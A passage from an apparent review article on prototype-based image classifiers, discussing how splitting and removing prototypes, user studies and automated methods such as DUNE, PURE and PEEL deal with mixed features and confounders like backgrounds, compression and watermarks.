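| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
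| Split prototypes rated more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between users and program | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Time in minutes and seconds | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |
| Decisions per person | 120.4 | 113.2 | 95.2 |

After the first judgement, a split took 12 decisions (ten labels and two ratings), and people in the bird group needed about three seconds per decision. A single graphics card could split ten prototypes in under an hour, but keeping up with people in real time took more computing power, so Michalski and colleagues used machines with eight cards and let in at most two participants at once.

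The high ratings are harder to interpret because the study had no control condition. The rating page told participants that the upper set came from an earlier step and that the lower one was "generated based on your classification". People who have just spent several minutes sorting patches may favour the result of their own work, or guess which answer the researchers hope for. The ratings are well above the 50% expected from random choice, but the study can't distinguish a real improvement from this kind of bias. Showing the two sets unlabelled and in random order would have reduced the problem. As a control, some participants could also have rated a sham split that ignored their labels.

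The first question has a similar weakness. Michalski and colleagues asked participants whether they could divide the patches into at least two distinct groups, and told them that the prototype was inconsistent if they could. Almost any ten photographs can be divided somehow. The researchers treat the high share of yes answers as evidence that the program finds prototypes that people consider inconsistent. To show that, they would have needed to include some prototypes that the program hadn't flagged.

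The ratings also leave out every prototype that a participant judged consistent, because it was never split. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives a rough estimate of how often a flagged prototype led to what the user considered an improvement. The result is 81% for birds, 72% for cars and 57% for pets.

The results for pets are the most puzzling. Users agreed on only half of the labels, about as often as if they had chosen between A and B at random, yet they rated 80.4% of the split prototypes as more consistent. Personalisation may have worked, giving each user a split that made sense to them. Or people may approve of any split that follows their own labels. Showing participants a split based on someone else's labels would help distinguish these explanations.

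Other researchers could run such controls if they had the code. Michalski and colleagues describe a documented repository under the permissive MIT License, but the only code they link to is the original PIP-Net's. The paper appears to be available only as a preprint. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists it under 2025 without naming a journal or conference.

### Prototypes that mix more than two features

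Michalski and colleagues suggest that the low agreement on pets came from prototypes with more than two main features. If a prototype matches ears, paws and tails, one person may label ears and paws as A and B, while another chooses ears and tails. Because YoursProtoP makes only two copies at a time, Michalski and colleagues propose splitting such prototypes in several rounds, but they didn't test this.

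Several rounds might not be enough. The reference set consists of patches that activate other prototypes, so patches labelled "something else" don't seem to enter the training at all. Suppose the user labels ears as A and paws as B. The loss then doesn't constrain how the copies respond to tails, and both might keep an activation of 0.47 on them. Ears and paws reach 0.97 and fill the ten places on display. Each copy would look consistent and have a high purity but still respond to tails, and the user would see no tails to remove in another round. Adding the leftover patches to the reference set would discourage these hidden responses, though the model might then lose the tail as evidence.

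Methods that split features without human feedback can produce more than two parts. An early one, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), still separates a channel into only two concepts. It adds a third channel to restore the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) infers the number of concepts from the data. It takes the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation. Regions that activate the unit for different reasons should have different contributions, so a clustering algorithm groups the regions by their contributions and determines the number of groups. Each group gets its own subunit.

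The subunits divide the original weights among themselves. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 on a signal for beaks, 3 on a signal for feathers and 1 on a signal for edges. If only heads rely on the first signal, only wings on the second, and both on the third, the subunits get these weights:

| | Beak signal | Feather signal | Edge signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Head subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
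| Wing subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

DUNE's two subunits add up exactly to the original unit, so the network's predictions stay the same however many units Bağcı and colleagues split. YoursProtoP can't guarantee this, as its falling accuracy on FunnyBirds shows. But the later layers of a network split by DUNE receive only the sum, so a classifier can't give heads more weight than wings unless someone changes a subunit by hand. YoursProtoP gives each new prototype its own weights in the final layer.

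*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also lets each class use the separated concepts. It starts with a classifier that assigns at most five features to each class, then splits each feature by clustering the network's internal activity on the images that activate it. A statistical criterion that weighs fit against complexity sets the number of clusters. Each class then uses only the concept that appears in its images instead of the whole mixed feature, so a feature that matches both wings and headlights no longer counts towards the car class when the photograph shows a bird.

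To test the splitting method, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained classifiers on a combined collection of bird and car photographs. Many features mixed birds with cars, though nobody would expect the two to share a concept. The method split all the mixed features into birds and cars without error, across a range of networks. This is a clearer test than user ratings, but birds and cars are much easier to tell apart than heads and throats.

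They also found that splitting can improve predictions. They measured the size of *prediction sets*, which are lists of possible labels long enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, splitting reduced the lists that included the correct label 88% of the time to 66% of their original length. This suggests that mixed features had been raising the scores of wrong classes.

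DUNE and MonoQPM both decide which patches belong together without human input. Their clusters follow differences inside the network, which may not match the division a user wants, such as one based on throat colour. A method like YoursProtoP could still use the number of clusters to offer the user three or four labels when the patches seem to need them.

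## How splitting differs from removing

A person who removes a concept asserts that the model should not use it. Someone can split a concept they consider to be two things without deciding whether the model should use either. The two operations fix different faults, and a model can need both, although Michalski and colleagues present splitting as a step beyond earlier work on removing confounders.

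| | Removing | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| What the person asserts | "This should not count" | "These are two things" |
| Concepts available to the model afterwards | One fewer, unless retraining puts another in its place | One more |
| Predictions | Should change wherever the confounder misled the model | Should stay the same |
| Success | Higher accuracy on images where the confounder is missing or misleading | More consistent prototypes at equal accuracy |

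The standards in the last row aren't interchangeable. When Nauta and colleagues switched off the prototypes for coloured patches in skin photographs, accuracy on the ordinary test set fell slightly. That drop was a failure by the standard for splitting, but switching off the prototypes also stopped the model from calling nearly every malignant lesion benign when a patch was pasted into the photograph.

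A consistent prototype can still represent a confounder. For example, a prototype whose ten patches all show branches is perfectly consistent, and splitting a mixed prototype can produce one like it. The split gives the confounder its own prototype, which a person can then remove, but does not by itself reduce the model's reliance on the confounder.

### A prototype that matches heads and branches

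In an example with invented numbers, a PIP-Net prototype has a weight of 2.0 for one bird species. Six of its ten best-matching patches show heads and four show branches. One photograph shows only the head and another only the branch, each with an activation of 0.9, so the prototype adds 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the species' score in both cases. It also adds 1.8 for a third photograph that shows both, because max-pooling keeps only the highest activation.

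The table shows the prototype's contribution after each edit, counting both halves after a split. It assumes that every edit works perfectly and that any weight not set to zero stays at 2.0:

| Edit | Only the head | Only the branch | Head and branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Delete the prototype | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbid the four branch cut-outs | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Split the prototype | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
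| Split it, then remove the branch half | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Deletion loses the head along with the branch. Forbidding the branch cut-outs keeps the head's 1.8, and so does splitting followed by removal.

Splitting alone leaves the branch's contribution at 1.8 and can make things worse. In the third photograph, the branch now adds 1.8 of its own, and will keep doing so until someone removes the branch half or training lowers its weight.

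Each edit can go wrong. After a deletion, refitting the final layer may give more weight to another prototype that also matches branches.

Forbidding the cut-outs may fail in ProtoPNet, the kind of model Bontempelli and colleagues designed this method for, because each prototype is a single point and its activation depends only on distance. Suppose a head and a branch both lie 0.1 from the prototype, so each has an activation of about 4.6. They are then at most 0.2 apart, so even if the prototype moves exactly onto the head, the branch still has an activation of at least 3.3. To lower the branch's activation to 0.2, the prototype has to move about 2 away from the branch. That puts it at least 1.8 from the head, so the head's activation falls below 0.3 too.

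If the embedding layer stays frozen, as it did in Bontempelli and colleagues' experiments, the penalty can't separate a head and a branch this close together. Training the embedding layer could move them apart, and storing the six heads as valid patches would help keep the prototype near them. PIP-Net doesn't have this geometric problem, because its prototypes don't depend on distances, but Enouen and Galhotra saw no improvement when they adapted the forgetting loss to it.

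Splitting also requires the network to represent heads and branches differently. Even then, four patches may not cover every kind of branch, and the half meant for heads may still match the kinds they leave out.

The weights are another risk. Michalski and colleagues reset both halves' weights after a split and refit them on the training images, where the branch still predicts the species. If the refit gives the head a weight of 1.2 and the branch 2.8, removing the branch half leaves the head with a contribution of only 1.08. Setting the branch half's weight to zero before the refit would probably be better, because the refit would then fit the head's weight without relying on the branch.

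### Evidence on splitting before removing

No published study seems to have split a mixed prototype, removed the half that shows a confounder and measured the result, though related experiments give some idea of what to expect. A good test would compare removing only that half with deleting the whole prototype, using photographs in which the confounder appears with the wrong species.

Removing whole units seems to work less well when they mix features. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), researchers ranked a network's neurons by how much they responded to the background and trained a linear classifier on only the least affected ones. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, keeping 50 neurons significantly improved worst-group accuracy, and keeping 260 still improved it somewhat. With DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model,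 they found no such gain. They think the most likely reason is that its individual neurons are neither purely spurious nor purely valid. If they are right, some networks need their mixed features split before removal can help.

Splitting a channel can separate two features well enough to remove one without the other, at least when the features are very different. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a ResNet-50 channel that responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Across all the mixed channels the method found in one layer, the new channels averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of their own concept, and −9% or −21% on images of the other concept. Switching off one half should therefore leave the other largely intact, though the researchers didn't try it.

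However, their method wouldn't help separate the head from the branch. It finds channels that matter to two classes and separates the features by class label. A confounder usually appears in the same class as the feature it accompanies, so the method can't use the labels to separate them.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* gives examples of switching off a feature that is already separate. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers in a photograph of a tropical kingbird, which has a yellow chest, changed the prediction to gray kingbird, a similar species with a gray chest. Suppressing a feature for the black necklace of a Canada warbler changed the prediction to a similar warbler without one. Both features are good evidence for the species. These selected examples show that removing a separated feature can have a specific effect, but not that it makes a classifier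 more reliable.

### Moving concepts between slots

Some models let a person both remove and split concepts. Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Disentanglement*, built one that describes an object by its colour, shape and size. Each category has six *slots*, and each slot holds a learned vector meant to represent one concept, such as blue. The network picks a slot in each category and learns to redraw the image from these choices, rather than to classify it.

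To pick a slot, the network computes the similarity *s* between the image and every slot in the category, then sharpens the result:

$$\Pi_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

If a category had only two slots, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, a τ of 1 would give them values of 0.55 and 0.45, while a τ of 0.05 would give them 0.98 and 0.02. Stammer and colleagues lower τ in steps during training, so that one slot eventually gets nearly all the weight.

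Training uses pairs of images that share a known category, such as a blue circle and a blue triangle. The software swaps the two colour codes before the network redraws the images. If the colour code also contained the shape, both drawings would be wrong, so the network learns to keep colour and shape apart.

The person can make four kinds of edit:

- forbid a slot, with a rule such as "never detect this concept"
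- require a slot for a chosen set of images
- assign a new concept to an empty slot
- add a whole new category, which takes new pairs of images

Splitting a concept means requiring some of the images that share a slot to use an empty one instead. In two training runs, the network had put pentagons and circles in the same slot, so Stammer and colleagues marked all the pentagons in the training set and added a penalty that moved them to an empty slot. In every run, they also forbade slots that the network rarely used for a concept, so that each concept kept only its main slots.

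They measured the result by training simple classifiers to read the object's properties from the slot values. A decision tree averaged 99.92% accuracy over five runs before the edits and 100% afterwards. The first score left almost no room for improvement, and it suggests that the values already distinguished pentagons from circles in some other way, even when both shapes mainly used the same slot. The split probably made the representation easier for a person to read without adding much information, and classifier accuracy is a poor measure of that kind of improvement.

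Stammer and colleagues also added a half-circle shape and a new category for white spots, and both additions made the new properties easier to read from the slot values. They kept training the network on earlier images while it learned the half-circle so that it wouldn't forget the old shapes.

The researchers simulated all the users, and every image showed a single flat shape on a plain background. They suggest the network could learn to ignore a confounder the way it initially ignored the spots, but they didn't test this.

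### Editing a table of stored examples

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024), a later model from the same university department, learns concepts without pairs or labels. An encoder first separates a picture into objects and describes each object with several blocks of numbers. Ideally, each block covers one attribute, such as colour. A clustering algorithm then groups each block's values across many objects, and each group becomes a numbered concept.

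The model stores an average vector and some examples for each concept. To describe a new object, it finds the nearest stored vector in each block and uses that vector's concept number. A person can look at the examples and edit the table in three ways:

| Edit | What happens in the table |
|---|---|
| Merge two concepts | Their stored vectors get the same number |
| Delete a concept or a single example | The stored vectors disappear |
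| Add a concept or an example | New vectors go in, under a new or existing number |

The person can also fine-tune the encoder when the blocks themselves are poor. The model has no edit called splitting, but someone could split a concept by giving some of its stored vectors a new number. The paper doesn't test this.

Deleting a concept from the table differs from removing it in the sense used for prototypes. The model always picks the nearest stored vector, so if someone deletes grey and other colours remain in the block, grey objects get the number of the nearest remaining colour. If that is purple, a classifier could use purple as a sign of grey. To correct a confounder, the researchers therefore needed another edit, which sets the concept's value to zero before the classifier receives it.

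They tested this on a version of the CLEVR-Hans scenes with one object per class rule, where the confounder was again the grey of the large cubes. A classifier that used the model's concepts scored 99.22% on images with this confounder and 79.29% on images without it. Setting the grey concepts to zero and retraining the classifier improved accuracy on images without the confounder. This worked better than penalising the classifier when its explanations used grey, the approach Stammer and colleagues had taken in *Right for the Right Concept*. The comparison used only one trained model.

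This edit has the same weakness as deleting a mixed prototype. In one explanation of the class with large grey cubes, the classifier used three concepts for grey, one for large objects, and one for objects that were either red or grey. Setting the last concept to zero would also discard information about red. None of the three classes depends on red, so the test couldn't have revealed the loss.

A larger experiment tested deletion and merging on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. The solver gets a few example pictures for each digit, and one misread picture can make the puzzle unsolvable. A program that simulated a human user deleted concepts that were unimportant for predicting the objects' true attributes. GPT-4 also chose concepts to delete or merge, based on pictures of their examples. The simpler puzzles use only shape and colour, while the harder ones add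 size and material. The table shows the share of puzzles solved:

| Revision | Simpler, 1 example per digit | Simpler, 10 examples | Harder, 1 example | Harder, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 63.2% | 0.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 61.8% | 1.1% | 27.8% |
| Simulated human | 54.4% | 70.1% | 3.2% | 49.0% |

The simulated human helped most on the simpler puzzles with one example, probably because irrelevant concepts are more misleading when there is little other information. GPT-4 also helped on these puzzles, but it made the harder puzzles with ten examples less solvable. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent descriptions of the objects, which led GPT-4 to delete or merge too much. Results varied widely between the three trained models, with standard deviations of up to 43 percentage points.

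The simulated human had an unfair advantage because it chose using the true attributes, while a real person would have to judge the concepts from their pictures, as GPT-4 did. The Sudoku test also contains no confounder, so it measures whether deletion removes useless concepts, not misleading ones.

### Splitting neurons without a user

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split mixed neurons in an ordinary network without asking anyone what they show. They collect the 100 images that activate a neuron most. For each image, they calculate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed:

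$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here *A* with subscript *k* is the activation of the neuron they want to split, and *A* with subscript *i* is the activation of a neuron below it. If a lower neuron has an activation of 2 and raises the upper neuron by 0.5 per unit, it contributes 1. They use a clustering algorithm to group the images by these contributions, as Bağcı and colleagues later did in DUNE, but they have to choose the number of groups beforehand, usually two. Each group becomes a "virtual" neuron, and the software assigns a new image to the group whose average contributions are closest to the image's own.

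Virtual neurons leave the network unchanged, so its predictions can't change. But they have no weights of their own, so a user can't switch one off by setting its weights to zero. Bağcı and colleagues point out this limitation, which DUNE avoids by building the parts into the network.

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on three networks trained on ImageNet. They cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Crops grouped by PURE were more alike within each group and more different between groups than crops grouped by the network's activations. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons they examined became much more consistent when split in two. One of these had responded to both lipstick and wild boar. Other neurons seemed to respond to three features, so splitting them in two didn't separate the features properly.

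No people judged these results, and CLIP may not be a good substitute. One neuron responded to triangular shapes, including dog ears and the blades of toy windmills. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, but the neuron seemed to respond to the same feature in both. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a split should follow what the images look like or what the model responds to. For a neuron like this one, a method based on contributions may keep the dogs and windmills together even if a user wants them apart.

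## What people miss, and why corrections can fail

A person who marks or sorts patches assumes that the prototype responds to what the patches show. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on ProtoPNet. They found patches that matched the same prototype but looked different to people, and patches that looked alike to people but did not match a prototype equally well.

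### Patches that look right for the wrong reason

In the first experiment, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched, for example, the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would weaken this match and create a stronger one elsewhere in the image. No pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, a difference too small for people to see. In one example, the head prototype ended up matching the bird's stomach, and the model still named the right species.

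To see how often this works, they tried to move the five most active prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one base network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks on images with similar noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points. Such noise has to be designed for a particular model, so it matters mainly if someone wants to deceive the person inspecting that model.

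The second experiment needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species. This could easily happen by accident when photographs come from different sources. The compression became a confounder, and accuracy collapsed on test photographs without it:

| Base network | Training photographs | Accuracy, test photographs compressed by species | Accuracy, original test photographs |
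|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Half the species compressed | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Compressed at random | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Half the species compressed | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-34 | Compressed at random | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | Half the species compressed | 81.1% | 49.6% |
| VGG-19 | Compressed at random | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Inspecting the prototypes would not have helped a person notice this, because they still showed parts of birds and, on compressed photographs, matched the parts a person would expect. Someone checking them for background such as branches and sky would have approved them.

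Compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever species it showed, removed the link between compression and species. Most of the accuracy gap then disappeared, although the activations still varied somewhat with compression. But a developer would have to suspect compression before trying this fix.

The highlighted rectangle can also mislead. A patch's embedding can depend on pixels outside the rectangle, because the layers of a convolutional network mix information from neighbouring areas, but people tend to read the rectangle as the part of the photograph that produced the activation. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the most active prototype and drew a rectangle around the top 10% of its activation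 map. They then changed only the pixels outside the rectangle, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the activation. If the activation depended only on pixels inside the rectangle, these changes would not affect it.

In ProtoPNet, the activation fell by 23.7% on average, and the model's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. Sacha and colleagues propose two changes to training. One is an extra loss term. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area hidden, and the loss penalises any difference between the two activation maps. The other covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. They tested both on ProtoPNet and three related prototype networks, and report the best version for each:

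| Model | Drop in activation, before | Drop in activation, after | Accuracy on unchanged photographs, before | Accuracy on unchanged photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

The remedy does not reduce accuracy here, though the extra loss term makes training about 40% longer. The remedy hardly helped ProtoPool. TesNet had little to repair, possibly because it compares patches with prototypes by projection instead of distance. PIP-Net was not among the four models.

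These are worst-case changes, and a different natural background would probably have a smaller effect. Still, they make activation precision weaker evidence that a correction has worked. A prototype can activate most strongly on the bird's head even when the sea behind the bird affects how strong that activation is. Pasting the bird onto another background, as Bontempelli and colleagues did, is a better test.

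### What people accept

People still have to interpret a display, even an accurate one. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to test how well laypeople use visual explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct answer. The researchers left out the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

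The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly:

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Correct answer picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

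Participants believed more than half of the incorrect predictions with every method, including ProtoPNet, which did best. A person who accepts most explanations is less likely to notice a confounder. Participants also rated their understanding lower after learning their results, and several said they had expected to do better.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar each prototype looked to the patch it matched. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that people's similarity judgments differ from the model's scores, but the ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence for this, because the reported significance levels suggest only about ten pairs of values. They also report "no significant negative correlation",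 which suggests that a negative value would have meant agreement. If so, −0.52 could indicate moderate agreement in a sample too small to confirm it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of the HIVE study. It argues that people give unreliable answers when they have to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that HIVE hides the activations and sorts the prototypes by class, which many prototype networks don't do.

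How well people agree depends heavily on what they are asked. Laypeople agreed 96% of the time on whether a patch covered a bird or background, but only half the time when they sorted the patches of pet prototypes. HIVE asked people whether a prediction was correct, which is harder than either task, so its results don't mean that people can't recognise a branch. They do suggest that asking people whether an explanation looks convincing is a bad way to find confounders.

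### Confounders nobody suspects

In most correction experiments, people knew what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people don't know this, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to a single class in the training images as a confounder.

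To confirm that a model relied on the confounder, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that switched to the confounded class. They called a model spurious if this share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every confounder and class. They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model.

Saliency maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the image contained them. But they also highlighted the tag for normal models, which ignored it, so someone could easily try to correct a fault that isn't there. On images without the tag, the maps for normal and faulty models differed considerably with three of the four saliency methods. That doesn't help much in practice, because a developer has no normal version of the model to compare with.

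They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some of them were warned about possible confounders. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
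|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on concepts chosen in advance, so they can reveal a confounder only if it is one of those concepts. Without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores each lowered the rating by one point. People may have noticed something, but the difference could also be chance, because warned participants who saw no explanations rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one.

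*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations of this kind may reveal unknown confounders. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test prototypes, which have a clear advantage over saliency maps. A saliency map can reveal a tag only if the user happens to choose an image that contains it. A prototype's patches come from the whole training set, so a prototype for the tag shows it even if nobody suspects it. People can still overlook that prototype in a long list. One participant in the Proto-RSet study missed seven confounded prototypes.

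This advantage applies only to confounders that a patch can show, such as a tag, a coloured square or a branch. Every saliency method failed to reveal the blurred background, and concept scores did poorly on it even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it explicitly. Compression, contrast and image tone pose the same problem because they affect every patch a little. Someone who compares ten equally blurred patches sees ten different backgrounds and no common object.

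Changing whole images is more promising for such confounders. A developer can compress, blur or brighten the test photographs and check whether the class scores change. Trying a standard list of changes takes little time, and nobody has to know in advance which one matters. If a change affects the scores, the developer can apply it at random during training, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with compression, or fit a direction to it, as Dreyer and colleagues did with brightness.

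### When one removal exposes another confounder

Even when the display is accurate and the person marks a real confounder, removing it can make the classifier worse on some images. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), who are not the researchers who developed R3, found this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which a classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. Each image combines a car with a background and a second object, and in the training images both usually match the type of car. The background matches in 95% of them, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same dataset. The training set has 4,000 images of each type of car, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, so class imbalance can't explain the results.

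Li, Evtimov and colleagues found on UrbanCars and ImageNet that reducing a model's reliance on one confounder increased its reliance on others. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, is meant to deal with several confounders without this effect.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation and new tests. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its author used AI tools for much of the theory, code and text, so it needs independent confirmation. Alavi removes a confounder by replacing it at random in every training image, for example by giving each bird a random background. In a simplified linear model, every feature has a strength *s*, and the classifier is right when the following sum is positive:

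$$M=s_{\text{object}}+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j$$

The sums run over the confounders that remain. A confounder is helpful in an image if it points to the correct class and misleading if it points to another. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the second object 1.5:

| Confounders removed | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
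|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Background | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once the background is removed, the classifier starts to misclassify images with a misleading object. The background used to outweigh the object, whose own weight hasn't changed. A drop in accuracy on these images therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to rely more on the object. The worst-case score still improves with each removal, from −2.5 to −0.5 to 1. Removing every confounder isn't always necessary, because the classifier is right even in the worst case once the car outweighs the remaining confounders combined.

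Alavi tested this on photographs of birds with two confounders, the background and a watermark. Removing the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. These losses were much smaller than the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background removed, 85.8% with the watermark removed, and 98.2% with both removed.

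The drop in accuracy can also be large. In another test, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial confounders. After Alavi removed four of them, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

### Whether further rounds solve the problem

One remedy is to inspect the model again and remove any new unwanted concepts. This worked for ProtoPDebug's bird model, where a second round removed the sea concept that the model had started using in place of branches and sky.

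Alavi's method, PEEL, automates the repetition. In each round, the software edits images in several ways, such as changing the background, and measures how much each edit changes the class scores. It retrains the model with the edits that change the scores more than harmless edits do, then tests again. PEEL found all four artificial confounders in every run, and its worst-group accuracy of 71.3% matched that of a model trained with the complete list of confounders. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. JTT, an older method that changes the weight of training images, closed the gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. These results confirm the original finding for one method and show that removing both confounders avoids the problem.

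These results required exact edits for every confounder. A version of PEEL that generated its own edits reached only 72.0% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Across the datasets, between 14% and 43% of the accepted edits meant to change the background actually changed it.

It is also easy to stop looking for confounders too early. When a model has eight confounders that all point to the same label, changing one rarely changes the prediction, because the other seven still push it toward that label. A test based only on predicted labels found no confounders in three of five runs, while one based on class scores found all eight. Someone who switches off a prototype to test its importance should therefore check the class scores as well as the label.

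Further rounds can't help if the network never learned the right features. In the test with four confounders, Alavi trained a network from scratch and then refitted only its final layer, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when the whole network was retrained. For a bird classifier pretrained on ImageNet, refitting the final layer was nearly as good as full retraining, at 95.7% compared with 98.2%. When Proto-RSet rejects a request to remove a prototype, the network may also lack the right features.

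### When the mark is wrong

People sometimes mark a good feature as a confounder, and the damage depends on what the software does with the mark. Random removals by Donnelly and colleagues and by Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that removing a few good features needn't lower accuracy much. Retraining on wrong information can do much more harm, since the model learns to ignore evidence it needs.

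Alavi measured this by adding faulty edits to the training images. The bird photographs were supposed to get a new background or watermark, but in a certain share of them the program also swapped the bird for one of the other class and kept the old label. The bird then becomes a less reliable guide to the label. If one confounder remains, the linear model tolerates a share of faulty edits up to

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

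where *p* is how often the bird originally agrees with the label and ρ is how often the remaining confounder does. With *p* = 1 and a watermark that agrees 90% of the time, the limit is 10%. Beyond that, the watermark predicts the label better than the bird. If no confounder remains, ρ becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

The real limits were lower. With only the background removed, a 5% rate of faulty edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi then revised the formula to account for one class making up only 21% of the images, which gave limits of 3% and 21%. These limits fit the results, but they are weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. In the cats and dogs test, accuracy fell gradually, with no sharp limit.

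The main safeguard Alavi tested is an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of each type of edit and discards types with too many errors. When the list of possible edits included one that swapped the bird, all 50 sampled examples of it were faulty, so it was discarded. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it. The training method matters too, because PEEL normally adds a penalty when the model gives different answers before and after an edit, which reinforces any mistake. With 10% of edits faulty and both confounders removed, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this penalty and 96.9% without it.

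Even if 50 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, and a 5% rate was enough to cause a 30-point drop. Ruling out a rate of 3% takes about 100 checks without an error. Audits can also reject good corrections. On celebrity photographs, where hair colour correlates with gender, one audit discarded the edit that changed gender directly, and the final model was no better than the original.

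In these experiments, a program generated all the mistakes at random. Real annotators probably make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by marking every unfamiliar shadow on an X-ray. Requiring most raters to agree, as Bontempelli and colleagues did, protects against one careless person but not against a misunderstanding that most raters share.

A malicious annotator could do more damage with fewer marks by concentrating them on one class. If someone spoiled the edits for one of 200 equally common bird species, a random sample of 50 edits would contain none of them about 78% of the time. Sampling each species separately would be more likely to catch the problem, but even ten checks per species would mean 2,000 checks.
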